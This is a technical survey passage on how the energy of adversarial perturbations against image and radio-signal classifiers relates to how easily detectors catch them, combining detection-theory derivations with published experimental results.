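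Perturbations this small can fail when the attacker rounds the image to 8 bits. Where rounding undid the attack, Carlini and Wagner repaired it by adjusting one value at a time, which worked in every case. Their attack can also require the target label to lead by a chosen amount, and they used the resulting high-confidence examples to fool a second network as well. An attacker who cannot inspect the target network may therefore want to use more perturbation energy than the minimum.

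### Three norms on game-playing networks

Huang and colleagues tested their three versions of the attack on networks playing Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the networks with three algorithms and averaged the scores over ten runs. All the networks were vulnerable. Deep Q-networks were the most vulnerable, especially to sign steps in every game except Chopper Command.

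The linear calculation suggests why the L1 version did the most damage at a given ε. The sign step spreads the total change evenly, so each unit of change raises the loss by the average size of a gradient entry. The L1 version raises it more because it puts all the change on the largest entries. But it also uses about a thousand times the energy, so its L2 norm is about 32 times as large. It raises the loss more per unit of L2 norm only if the entries it selects are more than 32 times the average. The experiment matched the L1 attack by total change, not energy, so it doesn't show that concentrating a perturbation saves energy.

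The concentrated changes could also be easy to see. In one Pong example, the L1 attack added a false ball below the real one, and the network missed the real ball. Huang and colleagues recommend this version for cases where the changes don't have to be imperceptible.

### Spreading a fixed total of change

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, October 2026) examines how an attacker should distribute a fixed L1 budget over the pixels. It measures the spread by the "effective support", ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which is roughly the number of values that carry the change. The energy, ‖δ‖₂², therefore equals the squared L1 norm divided by the effective support. For a fixed L1 norm, the energy is lowest when the attacker changes every value by the same magnitude. The sign step does this and has an effective support of N.

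Attacks designed for an L1 budget tend to concentrate the change on a few values. Shirian and colleagues capped the change to any single value and reran three such attacks under that cap. With caps of 32/255 or less, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success rate across 18 combinations of attack, normally trained network and dataset, and the median effective support nearly tripled. At the same total change, that increase in support would cut the energy to roughly a third.

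An attack can succeed with little energy. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, an attack with a per-value cap of 4/255 and a total change of at most 20 changed the label of 85% of the images. Compared with uncapped perturbations of the same total change, the cap raised the median effective support from 215 values to 1,770, which cuts the energy about eightfold. The median energy was at most 20²/1,770, or 0.23. A sign step on an image of this size has ten times that energy at 1/255 and over 600 times at 8/255.

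The attacker has to search again under the cap. On a CIFAR-10 network, one attack succeeded on 92% of images when it searched within a cap of 16/255, but on only 4% when Shirian and colleagues clipped its finished perturbations to the same cap. Results varied more on adversarially trained networks. On two networks trained against L-infinity attacks, one of the L1 attacks kept less than 95% of its original success rate under every cap.

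*Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) addresses attacks that spread the change too evenly across pixels. All the networks tested had some adversarial training. The attacker could change the values by 4/255 on average, with a cap of about 12/255 at each pixel. Ordinary attacks put 10.6% to 11.3% of the change on the tenth of pixels with the largest gradients, close to the 10% of an even spread. Shirian and Vadaei added a term to the attack's objective that rewards change where the gradient is above average and penalises it elsewhere. With this term, the share rose to between 19% and 30%, and the success rate was 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points higher than that of the best ordinary attack.

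Part of this gain did not depend on the gradient. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 10.2% of images without the extra term, 14.2% when the term used a randomly shuffled map, and 19.6% with the real map. Concentrating the change helped only up to a point, as success peaked at 20.6% and fell to 14.7% when the term had too much weight. The gain also took more energy, because spreading the same total change less evenly requires more, up to about three times as much if every altered value moves by 12/255. Shirian and Vadaei also report more perceptual distortion.

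Both results fit the L2 calculation, in which the most efficient change is proportional to the gradient, even though one favours spreading the change and the other favours concentrating it. A typical L1 attack concentrates the change more than the most efficient one does, and a sign step spreads it more evenly. Neither paper tried to minimise energy, so neither tests the calculation directly.

### Where the linear argument fails

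The derivations so far rely on the gradient staying constant along the whole perturbation. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of input space, and its gradient changes from one region to the next. Petersen and Zech prove that the shortest-step formula still produces an adversarial example for a two-class ReLU network if the step stays inside the region around the original image and the true class doesn't change within that distance.

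In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested whether real attacks stay inside one region. They devised an algorithm that finds every region boundary on a straight line between two inputs, and ran it on lines from test images to their sign-step versions. The lines crossed many regions, and for normally trained networks the regions were a median of 1.36 times as dense along the sign direction as along a random direction. Crossing a boundary would matter little if the gradient barely changed there, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along, and found an average error of more than 250%. They conclude that their results falsify the basic assumption of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation.

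Carlini and Wagner found that the target label's score (before its conversion to a probability) rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to their adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 over the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is compatible with Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding, though the two seem to conflict, because the score along a line depends only on the part of the gradient that points along it. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared whole gradients, which can differ greatly in other directions. Carlini and Wagner also used an optimiser that kept the perturbations small.

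The linear calculation can therefore estimate the gain along a particular line fairly well even when the starting gradient is a poor guide to the best direction further out. This is a good reason for DeepFool to recompute the gradient after every step. It also means that a single step may fail even with extra energy. On some datasets, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not make the sign step fool a network on every image even with a very large ε. The linear calculation should be more accurate for adversarially trained networks, because Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear regions in them for the same change in input.

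## Why more energy makes detection easier in theory

Using a larger ε than an image requires takes no extra computing time, but it may make the perturbation easier to detect. When the clean input is pure random noise, the exact difference can be calculated with detection theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use in radar and radio.

Suppose the N values in a clean input n are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which engineers call white noise. Suppose also that the attacker chose δ without regard to n. The detector receives either x = n or x = n + δ and has to decide which.

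Images do not fit this model well, because neighbouring pixels have similar values and photographs differ from one another in brightness and contrast by far more than an attack changes them. The model fits better if a detector first subtracts a good prediction of the picture, such as a smoothed copy, though the remainder still contains edges and texture. The sign step also depends on its input, because the gradient does. The model is still useful because it isolates the effects of energy and dimension.

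### A detector that knows the pattern

If the detector knows δ, it can multiply each received value by the matching entry of δ and add up the results:

T = δ·x = δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δ_N x_N

For a sign step, a matched filter adds the input values that the attack would raise, subtracts those it would lower, and multiplies the total by ε.

On a clean input, T averages zero. Each term has variance δᵢ²σ², so the total has variance σ²‖δ‖₂² and standard deviation σ‖δ‖₂. On an attacked input the noise contributes the same spread, but the perturbation adds δ·δ = ‖δ‖₂² to the total. The gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is

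‖δ‖₂² / (σ‖δ‖₂) = ‖δ‖₂/σ = ε√N/σ

This gap, called the separation, determines the detection rate. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the clean average. A separation of 1.645 gives a detection rate of 50%, and 3.3 gives 95%.

No test does better than a threshold on T. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that the best test at any false-alarm rate is a threshold on the ratio of the received data's probability with the attack to its probability without it. In Gaussian noise this ratio is exp((δ·x − ‖δ‖₂²/2)/σ²), which increases with T, so a threshold on T is equivalent to a threshold on the ratio.

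In white noise, the shape of a perturbation with a given energy doesn't affect how easily a detector that knows the pattern can find it. A sign step is exactly as easy to detect as a single bright dot of the same energy. This changes when the background is not white.

### A detector that does not know the pattern

A sign step has a different pattern for every image. Consider a defender who knows ε but has no idea of the signs, so that every combination of pluses and minuses seems equally likely. Adding up the values with any fixed weights is then useless on average. But the attack also makes the squared values slightly larger, and the defender can add those up:

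‖x‖₂² = ‖n‖₂² + 2n·δ + ‖δ‖₂²

The square of a Gaussian value has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴, so the energy of a clean input averages σ²N with a standard deviation of σ²√(2N). The attack adds ‖δ‖₂² = ε²N. The middle term averages zero because the attacker ignored the noise. The separation is therefore

ε²N / (σ²√(2N)) = (ε/σ)² √(N/2)

The middle term widens the spread for attacked inputs by a factor of √(1 + 2(ε/σ)²), which is close to 1 unless ε is a sizeable fraction of σ. Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, does the same calculation to contrast this case with attackers who see the noise before choosing their signs and are much harder to detect.

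A cleverer test could improve on this only slightly when ε is small. With unknown signs, each attacked value comes from an equal mixture of two Gaussians, one centred on +ε and the other on −ε. The ratio of probabilities for a single value is then approximately

1 + (ε²/2σ²)(x²/σ² − 1)

which depends on x only through its square. Testing the total energy is therefore close to the best that this defender can do.

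### How the thresholds fall with dimension

Detection starts to become possible when a test's separation reaches 1. This happens at a budget of ε = σ/√N for the matched filter and ε = σ(2/N)^(1/4), or roughly σ/N^(1/4), for the energy test.

With σ = 0.1, the matched filter starts to work on a CIFAR-10 photograph at about 0.46/255 and the energy test at about 4.1/255. On a 224 × 224 colour image, these thresholds fall to 0.07/255 and 1.5/255. The larger image has 49 times as many values, which divides the matched filter's threshold by 7 but the energy test's by only 2.6.

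The matched filter's threshold energy for detecting a perturbation is about σ², whatever the dimension N. The energy test's threshold is about σ²√(2N), so a fixed amount of energy becomes harder for it to detect when spread over more values. At a fixed ε, however, both tests improve as N increases, because the perturbation's energy grows in proportion to N, which is faster than √N.

Enlarging the photograph raised the perturbation's energy 49-fold but left the peak signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. In white noise, detectability depends on the total energy, so the attack on the larger input is easier to detect even though each value changes by the same amount, because the detector averages over more independent noise. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so a larger photograph may help a detector much less.

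### CIFAR-10 in numbers

The table shows results for both tests on inputs with 3,072 values, σ = 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The value of σ is only illustrative.

| ε | Energy added | Matched filter: separation | Matched filter: detection rate | Energy test: separation | Energy test: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 70% | 0.06 | 6% |
| 2/255 | 0.19 | 4.3 | 99.7% | 0.24 | 8% |
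| 4/255 | 0.76 | 8.7 | over 99.9% | 0.96 | 25% |
| 8/255 | 3.02 | 17.4 | over 99.9% | 3.9 | 98% |

The last column allows for the wider spread of attacked inputs. Without that correction the figure at 8/255 would be 99%.

A clean input in this model has an average energy of 30.7, with a standard deviation of 0.78. A sign step at 8/255 raises the average energy by almost four standard deviations, while one at 2/255 raises it by about a quarter of one. Cutting ε to a quarter divides the matched filter's separation by four and the energy test's by 16.

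Using a larger perturbation than necessary can therefore make an attack much easier to detect. If 2/255 would have changed the label, an attacker who uses 8/255 raises the energy test's detection rate from 8% to 98%. The smaller budget would hardly have helped the attacker evade a matched filter.

The table does not show that the energy test requires a very accurate value of σ. If the noise in a clean input has a standard deviation of 0.105 instead of 0.1, its expected energy rises by 3.15, which is more than the attack adds at 8/255. The matched filter is much less sensitive to errors in σ because its average on clean inputs is zero for any σ.

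### A defender who owns the network

The owner of a classifier can compute its gradients, and so has some idea of the signs an attacker would use. This puts the owner between the two detectors above. Suppose the owner guesses a share p of the signs correctly, and that the guesses have nothing to do with the noise. Using the guessed pattern in the matched filter gives a separation of

(2p − 1) · ε√N/σ

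This is the full matched filter when every sign is correct and zero when half are correct, the fraction expected from random guessing.

Against a weak attack, even a poor guess at the sign pattern helps a lot. At 2/255 in the CIFAR-10 example, guessing 60% of the signs correctly gives a detection rate of 22%, and guessing 75% correctly gives 70%, compared with 8% for the energy test. The two methods have equal separations when 2p − 1 = ε/(σ√2), regardless of N. To match the energy test, the owner needs to guess only 53% of the signs correctly at 2/255 and about 61% at 8/255.

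Such guesses are harder to get than the formula suggests. The owner has the received input, not the original, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradient can change considerably between the two. The attacker also used the gradient for the true label, which the owner doesn't know. The owner could try all ten CIFAR-10 labels, but that gives ten chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall false-alarm rate near 5%, the owner would have to allow only about 0.5% for each label. With 75% of the signs correct, the detection rate at 2/255 would then fall from 70% to 34%.

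The owner computes the guess from the same input that the filter tests, so the guess may correlate with the noise even in a clean input. The owner would therefore have to set the threshold by measuring the filter's output on clean inputs, instead of relying on the Gaussian formula.

### Radio and the power budget

Radio comes much closer to the model because heat in a receiver's electronics adds noise that is very nearly white and Gaussian, and engineers routinely simulate it that way. Most of the classifiers in this work identify a signal's modulation, the scheme a transmitter uses to encode bits in a wave. They take a short window of samples, each with two components called in-phase and quadrature, so a window of 128 samples has N = 256 values.

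In radio, the squared L2 norm is proportional to the physical energy that the perturbation carries during the window, and dividing the squared norm by N gives the average power per value. Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021), in *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, call the L2 norm a natural choice for this reason. Their attacker tries to use as little power as possible because a stronger signal is more likely to attract attention.

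Kim and colleagues follow the same reasoning when they impose the constraint ‖δ‖₂² ≤ P_max for stealth, but their experiments measure the accuracy of the classifier, not of a detector. The assumption that more energy makes detection easier remains common. In *Intelligent Disruption*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to regulate the power of several attackers transmitting at once, whose stray signals add up at each receiver and could reveal them.

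There are also reasons other than stealth to limit the perturbation's power. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) studies a transmitter that perturbs its own signal so that an eavesdropper misidentifies the modulation. The transmitter has limited power, so any power it uses for the perturbation is unavailable for the message. The perturbation also causes errors at the intended receiver.

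To comply with a power budget, a sign step must satisfy ε²N ≤ P_max, so the largest ε it can use is

ε = √(P_max/N)

P_max here caps the energy over the whole window, although its name suggests power. If the window doubles in length and P_max stays the same, ε has to shrink by a factor of 1.41. If P_max doubles as well, the average power and ε both stay the same.

Flowers and colleagues set ε from the ratio of the perturbation's energy to the signal's. Their signal has an energy of 1 per symbol, the basic unit of a modulated signal, and eight samples per symbol. A sign step changes both components of every sample by ε, so the perturbation has an energy of 16ε² per symbol. If the perturbation is 10 decibels below the signal, it has a tenth of the signal's energy, so 16ε² = 0.1 and ε is about 0.079. The budget formula gives the same value: a window of 16 symbols allows a total perturbation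 energy of 1.6, and √(1.6/256) is about 0.079.

A perturbation proportional to the gradient uses such a budget more efficiently, saving about 2 decibels if the gradient entries are Gaussian. Many radio papers use this version, sometimes under a misleading name. For example, Sahay and colleagues call their attack the fast gradient sign method, although it scales the gradient to a chosen L2 norm without taking its sign.

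Some radio work still uses an L-infinity budget. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) trains one of its comparison classifiers on PGD perturbations with a bound of 0.16. That limits the perturbation's power to 0.16² per value, but whether this is weak or strong depends on the scale of the signal.

### The perturbation-to-noise ratio

Sadeghi and Larsson proposed two measures of a perturbation's strength in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*. The perturbation-to-noise ratio divides the perturbation's power by the noise power, and the perturbation-to-signal ratio divides it by the signal's power. In decibels, the first equals the second plus the signal-to-noise ratio. If a signal is 10 decibels above the noise and a perturbation is 10 decibels below the signal, the perturbation-to-noise ratio is 0 decibels, so the perturbation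 is as strong as the noise. Sadeghi and Larsson take this level as the limit of imperceptibility, while Sahay and colleagues put the limit at 1 decibel, or 1.26 times the noise power.

A recorded input contains both signal and noise, so converting the ratio into a norm takes a little care. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) treats the total power as the sum of the two. The noise then makes up 1/(SNR + 1) of the total, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio as a plain number, and the allowed energy is

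‖δ‖₂² = PNR · ‖x‖₂² / (SNR + 1)

where PNR is the perturbation-to-noise ratio, also as a plain number. For an input with ‖x‖₂ = 1, an SNR of 10 and a PNR of 1, the energy is 0.091. A sign step on 256 values would use ε = 0.019.

For a sign step in noise of standard deviation σ, the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is ε²/σ². The separation is therefore √(N · PNR) for the matched filter and PNR · √(N/2) for the energy test. The next table gives the results for 256 values and a 5% false-alarm rate.

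| Perturbation-to-noise ratio | Matched filter: separation | Matched filter: detection rate | Energy test: separation | Energy test: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 16 | over 99.9% | 11.3 | over 99.9% |
| −10 dB | 5.1 | over 99.9% | 1.1 | 32% |
| −20 dB | 1.6 | 48% | 0.11 | 6% |

By this calculation, a receiver can easily detect a perturbation as strong as the noise. The perturbation doubles the measured energy, and natural variation over 256 values is far too small to explain that increase. Even a perturbation weaker than the noise at every value can stand out in the sum, so the usual definition of "imperceptible" is too loose if the receiver can look for the perturbation.

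In practice, though, the receiver also picks up the legitimate signal. When that signal is 10 decibels above the noise, a perturbation at noise level raises the total received power by only 9%. A moving transmitter or a passing vehicle can easily change the received power by more than that. The calculation therefore helps only if the receiver first removes the signal or measures power where the signal is absent.

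### How much power the attacks needed

Early simulations showed that perturbations of this strength were more than enough to make a classifier fail. Sadeghi and Larsson attacked a network that distinguished 11 types of modulation from windows of 256 values. For each wrong label, they searched for the smallest scaling of the gradient toward that label that changed the prediction, then used the label that needed the smallest scaling. With perturbations as strong as the noise, the network misclassified every input at all three signal-to-noise ratios tested. Perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise still reduced its accuracy considerably.

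That attack requires the attacker to know the exact input in advance. Sadeghi and Larsson therefore also built a universal perturbation, a single pattern designed for any input. At 10 decibels below the signal, it halved the network's accuracy. It worked almost as well when shifted in time, so the attacker did not have to synchronise with the transmitter. However, a defender who manages to record the pattern can build a matched filter for it and would only have to try the possible time shifts, a drawback they do not discuss.

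Flowers and colleagues tested a true sign step on a similar network. At 10 decibels below the signal, it pushed accuracy below that of random guessing. Gaussian noise needed 8 decibels more power, about six times as much, to do the same. In their example of a simple modulation that uses only the in-phase component, the sign step was easy to see in the other component, where it jumped between two levels.

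Flowers and colleagues also compared classifiers with windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples. The longest window gave the best accuracy when the perturbation was very weak. When the perturbation was less than 15 decibels below the signal, the order reversed and the shortest window did best. They had expected this because a longer window admits more of the attacker's energy. A longer window would also give a detector more of that energy to detect, so a higher input dimension helps both the attacker and the detector.

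### Attacks through the air

In those tests the researchers added the perturbation directly to the classifier's input, or assumed a simple channel. A real attacker has to transmit the perturbation, so it weakens with distance, and reflections change its strength and phase. When Kim and colleagues simulated these effects, attacks that ignored the channel did almost nothing at low power, but attacks designed for it still worked. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) found in a related conference paper, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, that knowing the channel helped an attacker more than knowing the exact input.

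Detection also depends on the channel, because a detector responds to the signal that arrives, and P_max limits only the signal the attacker transmits. The same transmission is easier to detect and does more damage when the attacker is close to the receiver.

Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, tested attacks with real radios placed 4 to 16 feet apart. Computing a new gradient for every input would have been too slow, so they used fixed patterns, either one for all signals or one for each type of modulation. The attacks still worked over the air, and at 4 feet the classifier's accuracy on attacked signals was slightly lower than in simulation. A cable synchronised the two radios' clocks, which removed one difficulty a real attacker would face.

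Their simulations also suggest a limit on how weak a practical attack can be. As they added more noise after the perturbation, the fixed patterns eventually stopped working, but PGD perturbations tailored to each input still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation. Noise that would hide a fixed pattern from a detector can therefore also stop the pattern from fooling the classifier.

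*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a very large difference between tailored and fixed perturbations. The attacks targeted networks that recognise individual devices by tiny imperfections in their transmissions, using recordings from commercial LoRa devices, a type of low-power radio. Against one network, tailored sign steps 54 decibels below the signal, or about 1/250,000 of its power, caused 87.2% of packets to be misidentified. Random noise of equal power had hardly any effect. A fixed, or universal, perturbation needed about 6,000 times the power of the sign steps (16 decibels below the signal) to reach a similar rate, 83.8%.

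Ma and colleagues consider tailored attacks impractical over the air, because the attacker would have to compute a new perturbation for each packet. They added their perturbations digitally to a processed version of the signal, so their ratios do not translate directly into transmitted power.

Some users of these attacks have little need for stealth. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) uses perturbations to stop outsiders from inferring people's movements from Wi-Fi signals. Its real-time tests with software-defined radios used perturbations only 3 to 4 decibels below the signal, or 40% to 50% of the signal's power. Such a perturbation would be at or below the noise only if the signal were barely stronger than the noise. The relevant limit was keeping the Wi-Fi link working, and 99.7% of packets still arrived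 intact at the lower power and 96.3% at the higher.

### An energy detector with dummy samples

Nordlund, Chen and Larsson (2023), in *Detecting Active Attacks in Over-the-Air Computation using Dummy Samples*, found a way to give an energy test the clean background it needs. In their system, which has no classifier, many devices transmit numbers at the same time, the radio waves add up in the air, and a server receives the average. An attacker can corrupt this average by transmitting too, and the server cannot tell who sent which part of the sum.

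In their better design, each device adds zeros, called dummy samples, to its data and scrambles the whole list with a secret rotation shared with the server. The server undoes the rotation and checks the positions of the zeros. These contain only receiver noise unless there is an attack, which adds part of the attacker's energy. The server raises an alarm if the total energy there passes a threshold. On average, the rotation spreads the attacker's energy evenly over all positions, so an attacker cannot escape detection by staying silent at particular moments.

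The mathematics matches the energy test above. With D dummy samples, noise power σ² and average received attack power β, the separation is √D · β/σ². Each dummy sample has two components, so N is 2D and √(N/2) is √D. However, the attacker's channel fades at random. Collecting more samples averages out the receiver noise but not the fading, so an attacker whose signal arrives very weakly may go unnoticed, though such a weak signal also does less harm to the average.

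Nordlund and colleagues simulated 100 devices, each sending 1,000 real values, and an attacker transmitting random noise at full power. Five dummy samples per device worked about as well as 100 in a simpler design without the shared secret, where each device sends random dummy values that don't cancel exactly and so add to the background noise. When the legitimate devices could use ten times the attacker's energy, the simpler design became much worse, while the one with the secret rotation was unaffected. The simulations assume that the attacker doesn't know about the dummy samples.

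## Detection rates measured at different budgets

Dummy samples gave Nordlund and colleagues a clean background, but a detector usually has to distinguish the perturbation from an image's edges, texture and grain. Several groups have measured detection rates by attacking images at a range of budgets and counting how many a detector flags. Detection usually improves as ε grows, as expected from the theory, but the budget at which it becomes reliable varies widely between networks, attacks and image sizes.

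### Predicting each pixel from its neighbours

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018) used one of the simplest tools of steganalysis, a filter that estimates each pixel from its eight neighbours. The filter adds half the value of each of the four direct neighbours and subtracts a quarter of the value of each diagonal one. The detector averages the differences between the actual and estimated values, giving less weight to pixels in textured areas, and flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold.

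The detection threshold was the highest score among 50,000 clean MNIST digits, and the detector raised no false alarms in testing. If the tests included all 10,000 clean test digits, the false-alarm rate is very probably below 0.03%.

The attack was PGD rather than the single-step fast gradient sign method, with 50 budgets from 0.01 to 0.5. It targeted two networks that Mądry and colleagues had published, one trained normally and the other on PGD examples at ε = 0.3.

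| ε | Detection rate, ordinary network | Detection rate, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 32.0% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 99.9% |

The dataset, detector, threshold and attack method were the same in both columns, so neither ε nor energy alone determines the detection rate. The filter caught 4.7% of attacks at ε = 0.30 on the adversarially trained network and 52.9% of attacks at ε = 0.10 on the ordinary one, although an attack at 0.30 can have nine times the energy of one at 0.10. The actual ratio may differ because clipping and early stopping reduce the energy, and Schöttle and colleagues did not report the norms needed to calculate it. They noticed that perturbations against the adversarially trained network changed more pixels in a homogeneous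 way, which brought the altered pixels closer to the filter's estimates.

The rates in the last column count every attacked image, including those that the network still labels correctly. The adversarially trained network resists most attacks up to about the budget it trained on, which makes the low rates less alarming. The filter starts to detect attacks at roughly the budget where the network starts to mislabel them. When Schöttle and colleagues passed only unflagged images to this network, the combined accuracy was at least 96% at every budget. They also state that the filter separates clean and attacked images perfectly above ε = 0.31 for this network, but that conflicts with their reported detection rate of 32% at 0.35.

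Detectors of other designs also fail when ε is very small. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) describes one that misses sign steps at ε = 0.0001 because its score changes only in proportion to ε². The energy test's separation shrinks at the same rate. Rounding to 8 bits would erase an attack this small. *ReLATE+* (2025) reports a similar pattern for time series. Its detectors did much worse at ε = 0.01 than at 0.1, and at 0.2 one caught nearly all examples from several attacks.

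### Fourier features

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and gives the strength of each. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) found in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* that attacks leave a regular trace in these strengths even where the changed pixels show no obvious pattern. They trained two standard classifiers to recognise the trace: logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Their black-box detector uses only the image, while their white-box detector also uses the feature maps inside the attacked network.

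These detectors were tested on AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks: two versions of PGD, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and the Square Attack. The attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify.

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, extended the comparison to the sign step, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. These are the results for the black-box random forest on CIFAR-10:

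| Attack | Attack success | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step, 8/255 | 95% | 100% | 4.7% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 7.7% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 57.3% | 56.0% |

Lorenz and colleagues did not publish the false-alarm rates, but their other figures imply them. They give the miss rate m, the share of attacked images that the detector fails to flag, and the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms:

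F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the detected attacks, FP the false alarms and FN the misses. If the test set has equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the false-alarm rate is

2(1 − m)/F1 − 2 + m

For the sign step, the miss rate m is 0 and F1 is 0.9772, which gives a false positive rate of 4.7%. This assumes equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, which is probably right because every rate in the table then corresponds to a whole number of images out of 300.

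The two minimum-norm attacks fooled the network every time, and the detector did no better than chance against them. With only 300 images of each kind, the gap between 46.7% and 42.0% for DeepFool could easily be luck. The detector's failure fits the energy account, since a DeepFool perturbation has far less energy than a sign step. But the attacks also distribute their changes differently, and Lorenz and colleagues did not report norms, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

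Their 2021 results suggest that a perturbation's shape also affects how easily it is detected. With logistic regression on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the black-box detector had an F1 score of 91% to 94% against the two versions of PGD but only 64% against the Square Attack, which is below the 67% a detector would score by flagging everything. The Square Attack also tends to end at the corners of the cube, so its energy should be about as high.

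### Success under detection

An attacker who faces a detector has to fool both the classifier and the detector. Lorenz and colleagues therefore multiply the attack's success rate by the detector's miss rate, and call the product the attack success rate under detection. The next table gives this rate for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, using the 2022 results for the black-box random forest. The last column is a rough estimate of the rate if the detector's threshold allowed 5% false alarms at every budget.

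| ε | Attack success | Miss rate | Success under detection | False-alarm rate | Estimated success under detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 7.7% | near 0% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 16% | 2% |
| 2/255 | 94% | 10% | 9.8% | 28% | 40% |
| 1/255 | 56% | 26% | 14.9% | 38% | 43% |
| 0.5/255 | 23% | 41% | 9.6% | 53% | 22% |

Success under detection peaks at a budget of 1/255. At large budgets, the attack almost always fools the network, but the detector catches it. At 0.5/255, the detector performs close to chance, but the attack usually fails to change the label. In the 2021 experiments, which used a more accurate network, success under detection also peaked at 1/255, at 11.3%.

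The peak in success under detection depends on how easily the attack fools the network. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, AutoAttack still fooled the network on 99.7% of images at 1/255, and success under detection reached 48.8%. At 0.5/255, success under detection was still 43.0%. Lorenz and colleagues regard budgets below 0.5/255 as unrealistic for images stored in 8 bits.

The published products understate the danger of small budgets because the false-alarm rate changes from row to row. At 1/255 the detector flagged 74% of attacked images, but it also flagged 38% of clean ones, which few real systems could tolerate. The last column corrects for this by moving the threshold, on the assumption that clean and attacked images have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width. A random forest's scores may not fit this assumption, and the estimate at 4/255 rests on a single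 missed image. Even so, the correction is large. The peak stays at 1/255 but becomes about three times as high, and 2/255 is almost as good for the attacker.

These tests also made detection easier, because Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack and budget and then tested it on that same attack and budget.

### Larger images

Lorenz and colleagues also attacked faces and ImageNet photographs at 32 × 32, 64 × 64 and 128 × 128 pixels. Fixed-budget attacks became easier to detect as the images grew. For the fast gradient sign method on faces at 32 × 32, the black-box random forest detected 82% of attacked images at a false-alarm rate of 32%. At 128 × 128, it detected all of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Detection of DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks stayed near chance at all sizes.

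Their AutoAttack results allow comparisons across image sizes at either a fixed ε or a fixed total energy. The rates below are for ImageNet photographs and the same type of detector, and the energies are the upper limit ε²N.

| Image size | ε | Energy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 8/255 | 3.0 | 89% | 34% |
| 64 × 64 | 8/255 | 12.1 | 96% | 39% |
| 128 × 128 | 8/255 | 48.4 | 99% | 33% |
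| 32 × 32 | 4/255 | 0.76 | 73% | 50% |
| 64 × 64 | 2/255 | 0.76 | 60% | 47% |
| 128 × 128 | 1/255 | 0.76 | 53% | 50% |

Perturbations were easier to detect in larger images when ε was fixed, but harder when the perturbation energy was fixed. At that fixed energy, the detector did no better than guessing on 128 × 128 images. The energy test in white noise predicts both trends.

The magnitudes of the effects fit the theory less well. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the separation at 8/255 rises from about 1.6 to 2.0 and then 2.9, whereas in white noise it would double at each step. The dependence between neighbouring pixels probably explains the smaller gain. The gain disappears if ε is small enough, and at 1/255 the black-box detector was at chance for all three sizes.

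Access to the network improved detection far more than a larger image did. At a budget of 1/255 on the 32 × 32 photographs, the white-box random forest caught 94% of the attacks with a 16% false-alarm rate, while the black-box detector could not distinguish the same perturbed images from clean ones. The amount of a perturbation's energy that a defender can use therefore depends on what else the defender can observe.

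### Training at one strength, testing at another

Because the attacker chooses ε, a detector may face budgets it was not trained on. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to the inner layers of an image classifier. Detectors trained at a small ε worked reasonably well at a larger one, but those trained at a large ε did not work well at a smaller one.

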